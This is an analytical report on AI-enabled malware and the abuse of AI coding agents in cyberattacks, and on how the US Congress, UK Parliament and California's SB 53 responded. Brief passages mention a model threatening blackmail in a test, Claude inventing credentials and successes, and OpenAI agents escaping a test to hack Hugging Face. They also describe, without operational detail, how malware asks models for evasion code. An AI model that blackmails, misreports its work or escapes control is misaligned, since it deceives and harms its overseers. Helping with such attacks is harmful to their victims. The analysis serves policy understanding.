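News outlets concentrated on the new malware. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported Google's claim to have found the first known use of such malware in a real attack. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) went further than GTIG's evidence. The summary of Geller's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) said that at least five families "use AI to reinvent themselves", which describes only PROMPTFLUX. At least one government body repeated the error. *Google Warns* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), said that multiple families modified their own code.

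GTIG's wording probably encouraged this. Its key findings name PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together and then list disguising their own code and generating code on demand as if both programs did both. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* made the opposite mistake by saying that the new techniques could not compromise a network, although GTIG had said this only about PROMPTFLUX.

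Security specialists disagreed about how much the discovery mattered. Nick Tausek of Swimlane told ITPro that malware able to adapt to its surroundings would be significantly harder to detect. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam compared the discovery to science fiction come to life and expected signature-based detection to work poorly against such malware. Swimlane and Exabeam both sell security software, as do most of the companies whose staff dismissed the threat.

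*AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) presents the best case against alarm. In it, Tony Gee of 3B Data Security called the discoveries "pretty minor" and cited malware researcher Marcus Hutchins's argument that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and requests one from Gemini, which doesn't have one either. This argument is strong for PROMPTFLUX as GTIG found it, since the program had no apparent way to test whether Gemini's code worked. It is weaker for PROMPTSTEAL, which requested only routine commands that a model can easily write.

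David Sancho of Trend Micro argued that relying on an outside model makes malware fragile and conspicuous. Google can cancel the access keys, and a call to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses it. But Sancho spoke as though all the families called Gemini, when PROMPTSTEAL used Hugging Face and QUIETVAULT used AI tools that the victim had already installed, so QUIETVAULT's traffic might look normal. Malware that carried its own model would avoid the problem, though Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed public example.

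Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4 found it reassuring that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT, though a large share may have missed them. The figures came from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines. Such a scan doesn't fully test whether a product would stop the malware once it started to act.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, conceded to O'Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental, but he called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and expected it to become practical soon. Gee thought companies had more urgent problems, since attackers could still cripple a large firm by phoning its help desk and asking for a password reset. Both views can be right, because PROMPTSTEAL showed that a state group would use the technique, and existing defenses could still deal with most of what GTIG had found.

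### What later evidence shows

GTIG's next update, in February 2026, supported the skeptics. It described HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for code to download and start a second program. HONESTCUE runs that code in memory, so it leaves no payload file on the disk. Each request looks harmless by itself, so it is hard for Gemini to refuse. But GTIG thought one person or a small group was still testing the idea, and said experimental techniques of this kind had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts".

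The May 2026 update has a better example of adaptive malware, PROMPTSPY, which ESET discovered. It takes control of Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the positions to tap or swipe. GTIG found that PROMPTSPY's operators could give it different goals, so the model's answers depend on the goal and the state of the phone. PROMPTSTEAL could not do this. The operators could also replace the Gemini keys remotely, which partly answers Sancho's point about canceled access. GTIG did not say how many phones PROMPTSPY had infected, and Google found no apps containing it on Google Play.

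The same update described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used in suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organizations, as AI-enabled. Their developers had used a model to write large amounts of useless code to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. A count of "AI-enabled malware" across GTIG's reports would therefore mix malware written with AI help with malware that uses AI while running.

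The largest count comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples and found 12 of them on customers' computers. The rest, about 97%, appeared only in research collections and test environments. Palo Alto's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, and that existing tools catch it.

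The study provides little evidence about the malware in GTIG's report. Its definition was broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. None of the 12 samples belonged to GTIG's five families, and Unit 42 describes none of them as querying a model while running. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that an AI probably helped write, and another was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations. The data from customers' computers also stop in June 2025, the month GTIG found PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX and two months before QUIETVAULT spread through nx.

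Another problem is that Unit 42 searched for exact file fingerprints, and a program that rewrote itself would have a new fingerprint each time. The search would therefore miss the kind of malware that most worried people in November 2025. The study is good evidence that most samples with an AI label were not attacking anyone in early 2025, but weak evidence about self-changing malware since then.

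Hutchins still held in 2026 that AI-generated malware was detectable. Scholes (2026) argues in *AI malware* that unskilled attackers who use AI get poor results. The post, written for the security company Expel, is based on interviews with Hutchins and one of his colleagues.

By late 2026, however, the most serious cases involved AI agents that attackers directed from outside the victim's network. GTIG's September update described how a criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours (SecurityWeek, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, 2026). In November, GTIG described what it believed to be the first attack run by AI from start to finish. The system, which GTIG named "exploit_agent", compared software before and after security updates to work out what the updates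 had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on the flaw (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The stolen data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

*Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) used the findings to promote Google's own AI security product, so Google had a commercial interest here too. Still, GTIG was right in 2025 to expect more AI in live attacks, though the biggest advance did not come from malware that rewrites itself. The new system used some models that ran on the attackers' own hardware, where no AI company could cut off access. It also made little effort to hide, and its attacks succeeded despite leaving obvious traces.

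## What legislators and governments did with the reports

Before 13 November 2025, legislators in Washington, Sacramento and London discussed AI and cyberattacks but apparently did not use the companies' reports. A web search found no congressional letter about the extortion case Anthropic reported in August, and two searches of British parliamentary questions and debates found none that cited the reports. These searches could easily have missed a remark in a hearing, and they did not cover the EU's institutions.

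### Congress and the Cyber Threat Snapshot

In July 2025 Anthropic showed House members a simulated AI-run attack on a replica of the network of Equifax, a credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025) is an AI-written summary of the session and may contain errors. According to the summary, Anthropic's Kevin Troy said that Claude could not carry out the attack unaided, but that with a purpose-built toolkit the experiment took under an hour and cost about ten cents. The discussion then turned to testing models before release.

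After the August report, Senator Cassidy (2025) did write to Anthropic, but about chatbots. He asked, for example, whether the company verified users' ages.

The Cyber Threat Snapshot of 31 October from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cites no AI company's report on the misuse of its models and omits GTG-2002, the extortion case that Anthropic reported. Its month-by-month list of major attacks on American networks gives a ransomware attack on Nevada's state government for August. The Snapshot does cite other companies' research, including figures from CrowdStrike and a Microsoft account of Chinese attacks through its SharePoint software. It mentions AI only in a figure from IBM, that one in six data breaches in 2025 involved attacks "driven by artificial intelligence". The committee does not define "driven", so the figure could include phishing e-mails written with a chatbot.

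The case would have been hard to list because most entries in the Snapshot name a victim and Anthropic had named none. The omission is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it appears.

In the press release for its *Threat Snapshot* (2025), the House Homeland Security Committee added that North Korean IT workers were using AI as a "force multiplier" to get remote jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic had both described such workers, but the release cites no source for the claim. The committee could equally have relied on the FBI, which the Snapshot lists among its sources.

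The committee offered three bills as remedies. They would improve coordination between federal agencies against Chinese threats, extend a program of cybersecurity grants to state and local governments, and renew legal protections for companies that share information about threats. As the committee describes them, none deals with AI models. The bills are a reasonable response if AI mainly speeds up old methods, as OpenAI had found. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly reported in September that the tools to defend against AI-assisted attacks already existed.

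The bill on information sharing mattered most to AI companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from liability for sharing threat information with the government. Members of both parties supported renewing it, but Axios reported that the renewal had stalled over changes proposed by Senator Rand Paul. His spokesperson denied that he had been unwilling to compromise. The act lapsed at the end of September, about a month after Anthropic said it had given the authorities technical indicators from GTG-2002. The lapse probably made it legally riskier for companies to give the government the details that their public reports left out.

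### The British Parliament

British politicians were worried about cyberattacks that autumn, mainly because of attacks on well-known companies. On 9 September the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy cited attacks on Marks and Spencer, the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover in a letter to the security minister (*Ransomware attacks on UK businesses and organisations*, 2025). The next day the Bishop of Oxford asked in the House of Lords whether the government's promotion of AI increased the risk of cyberattacks (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about use of AI in government work*, 2025).

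On 31 October a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a written question about preventing AI-driven attacks. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance, the AI Security Institute's research and a code of practice for securing AI systems, but did not cite any company's report.

### California's SB 53

California was writing a law on AI incidents when Anthropic's report came out. SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The largest developers must also explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators amended the bill on 5 September, nine days after the report. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

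The bill analyses that legislative staff wrote to brief members before votes on SB 53 show no sign that the report influenced the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, relies on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review from January 2025, for its passage on cyberattacks. It cites Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer, but does not mention the real extortion campaign that Anthropic had described two weeks earlier. The background section of the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) relies on a working group that Newsom set up after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The group had named AI-enabled hacking as a risk with growing evidence.

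The main provisions also predated Anthropic's report. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection already included incident reporting and a $1 billion damage threshold. The September amendments, made to address opponents' concerns, narrowed the bill. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

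Anthropic did not connect its report to the bill either. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) did not mention GTG-2002 and argued instead that without disclosure rules, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs.

### The extortion case under SB 53

A customer's crime counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it causes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

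- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These definitions come from the Assembly analysis of the final amendments. Two summaries of the signed law agree with them: the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) on reportable incidents, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* on the $1 billion threshold.

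If all 17 of GTG-2002's known targets had paid $500,000, near the top of the range of demands, the total would have been $8.5 million, or 0.85% of the $1 billion threshold. The attacker would have needed more than 2,000 such payments to exceed it.

Ransom demands are a poor measure of damage because victims can lose far more than the ransom. According to the Threat Snapshot, the insurer UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom after a 2024 attack that cost it at least $872 million. GTG-2002 stole data without encrypting it, so it probably disrupted its victims less, but Anthropic gave no estimate of their losses. It is also unclear whether recovery costs count as damage to property, or whether 17 break-ins count as a single incident.

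A clearer reason the case would not qualify is that the operator had given Claude Code detailed instructions. It is hard to say the tool acted without meaningful human oversight, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the campaign even if it had caused a billion dollars in damage.

SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, the public would have learned less from a mandatory report than from Anthropic's voluntary one, because incident reports to the state are confidential. The state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

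### The response to GTG-1002

Congress reacted within two weeks of Anthropic's disclosure on 13 November that a Chinese group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets. These included technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but people still had to approve the move from reconnaissance to break-in and decide what data to take.

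In a letter on 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. The three chairmen who signed it wrote that the case showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercially available American AI.

On 2 December, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst sent Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, a letter with six questions (Senator Hassan's office, 2025). They asked when Anthropic had told the government, whether the hackers had targeted US agencies, and whether Cairncross knew of other cases in which attackers had used an autonomous agent similarly. Anthropic had published a fairly similar case in August, but neither letter mentions it. Cybersecurity Dive saw the senators' letter as a sign of growing concern in Congress, though it noted that the White House's AI Action Plan contains little about cybersecurity.

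At the hearing on 17 December, Google vice president Royal Hansen told the committee about the malware that Google had reported in November (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). He repeated the claim of a "new operational phase" but called the development "nascent", a qualification missing from the summary of Google's report. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests what its models can do. In his written statement, he gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. He also acknowledged that Claude had frequently invented credentials and successes, which the operators then had to check. Neither man's written testimony mentions GTG-2002.

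Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript, shows the presiding chairman assuring witnesses that the subject was "not about slowing innovation".

British politicians cited the case too. An MP described it in a Commons debate on 10 December (Westminster Brief, *AI Safety*), and Lord Clement-Jones raised it in the Lords on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

Congress stayed interested in the subject. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). By June, the committee had also heard from Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat-intelligence unit, according to its *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

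### Why GTG-1002 drew more attention

One likely reason is that the attacker worked for the Chinese state. The committee's October press release was mostly about Chinese hacking, and its letter to Amodei repeatedly mentions state-sponsored actors. But Anthropic's August report had also described a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, and that apparently drew no response. Congress probably found it less alarming than attacks on major technology firms and banks.

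The other likely reason is that the attack was more autonomous. The senators and the House chairmen all repeated Anthropic's claim that this was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Anthropic had also called the August case unprecedented, and it described GTG-1002 as an escalation of vibe hacking, according to Gizmodo's *Congress Calls Anthropic CEO to Testify About AI Cyberattack Allegedly From China*. The two cases therefore differed in degree, but "without human intervention" is a much simpler claim for a legislator to use. Because GTG-1002 had both features, we can't tell from it which mattered more.

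The government shutdown explains less. It lasted from 1 October to 12 November, so it may have delayed a response to OpenAI's October report. But Congress had all of September to respond to Anthropic's August report, and the House committee published its Snapshot during the shutdown.

Timing explains why officials had not responded to Google's report, which came out only eight days before Anthropic's disclosure. The House committee took longer than that, 13 days, to write to Anthropic about GTG-1002.

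### How companies and advocates used the reports

OpenAI linked its June 2025 report to its wider policy program. In the introduction, it referred to its submission to the White House's AI Action Plan and called for "common-sense rules aimed at protecting people from actual harms". It presented its work against propaganda, scams and hacking as part of building "democratic AI". The cases suited this argument because many involved suspected users from authoritarian states, and OpenAI could ban the accounts involved without any new law.

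Anthropic made more specific requests after GTG-1002. Graham asked Congress to pass a law formally establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models before release. He also asked for transparency standards, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He argued that the limits had held back Chinese AI, forcing the hackers to use an American model, which allowed Anthropic to catch them.

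The argument about chip limits goes beyond the evidence. The hackers chose Claude, but the campaign doesn't show why, and the phishing group in OpenAI's October report had at least considered using DeepSeek. Chip limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Advocates of regulation wanted more of it than the companies did. Public Citizen had already used the August case to argue for regulation. After GTG-1002, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 would be too weak as a national standard, partly because it provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. As evidence of the danger, the group linked to coverage of GTG-1002 and to reports by OpenAI and Google. The Google report, from January 2025, had found that attackers gained no novel capabilities, so it is evidence that hackers misuse AI models but only weak evidence that a catastrophe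 is close.

Companies can benefit from warnings like these, and not only through publicity. If the warnings lead to regulation, a company loses little from rules it already follows. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it and many of its competitors had adopted. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind the bill, later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move is a reason to look closely at the relationship, though it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the group's findings.

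One good reply to this objection is that SB 53 exempted smaller developers from its heaviest requirements, so it was a poor tool for keeping startups out of the market. Another is that Anthropic's August report described a failure of the company's own safeguards, and Anthropic did not use the report to promote the bill. Motives are also often mixed. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) found that most informed observers saw both marketing and responsibility in Anthropic's later decision to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public.

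Independent evidence is more useful than guesses about motives. Computer Weekly reported on a study of crime forums. According to one of the researchers, most forum members lacked the basic skills to use AI effectively for cybercrime. This finding is a reason to doubt that AI is turning large numbers of beginners into hackers. It is much weaker evidence about state groups, which are unlikely to discuss their work on such forums.

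### Whether reporting laws cover customers' misuse

Of the three American state laws compared in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), only California's is in force in late 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California normally gives them 15 days, but the two bills defined incidents similarly, according to the Assembly analysis. In Congress, proposals to regulate AI had not moved forward by August 2026, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Its definition includes serious property damage that an AI system causes indirectly, so it may cover more of what customers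 do.

SB 53's limits became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that the state still needed to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

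Under SB 53, a developer in California must report a customer's misuse only in extreme cases, such as a weapon that kills more than 50 people or a billion-dollar theft that an AI carries out without meaningful supervision. The law would not require a report on an extortionist who directs a coding agent against 17 organizations. It probably would not require one on GTG-1002 either, since people approved the main steps and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.
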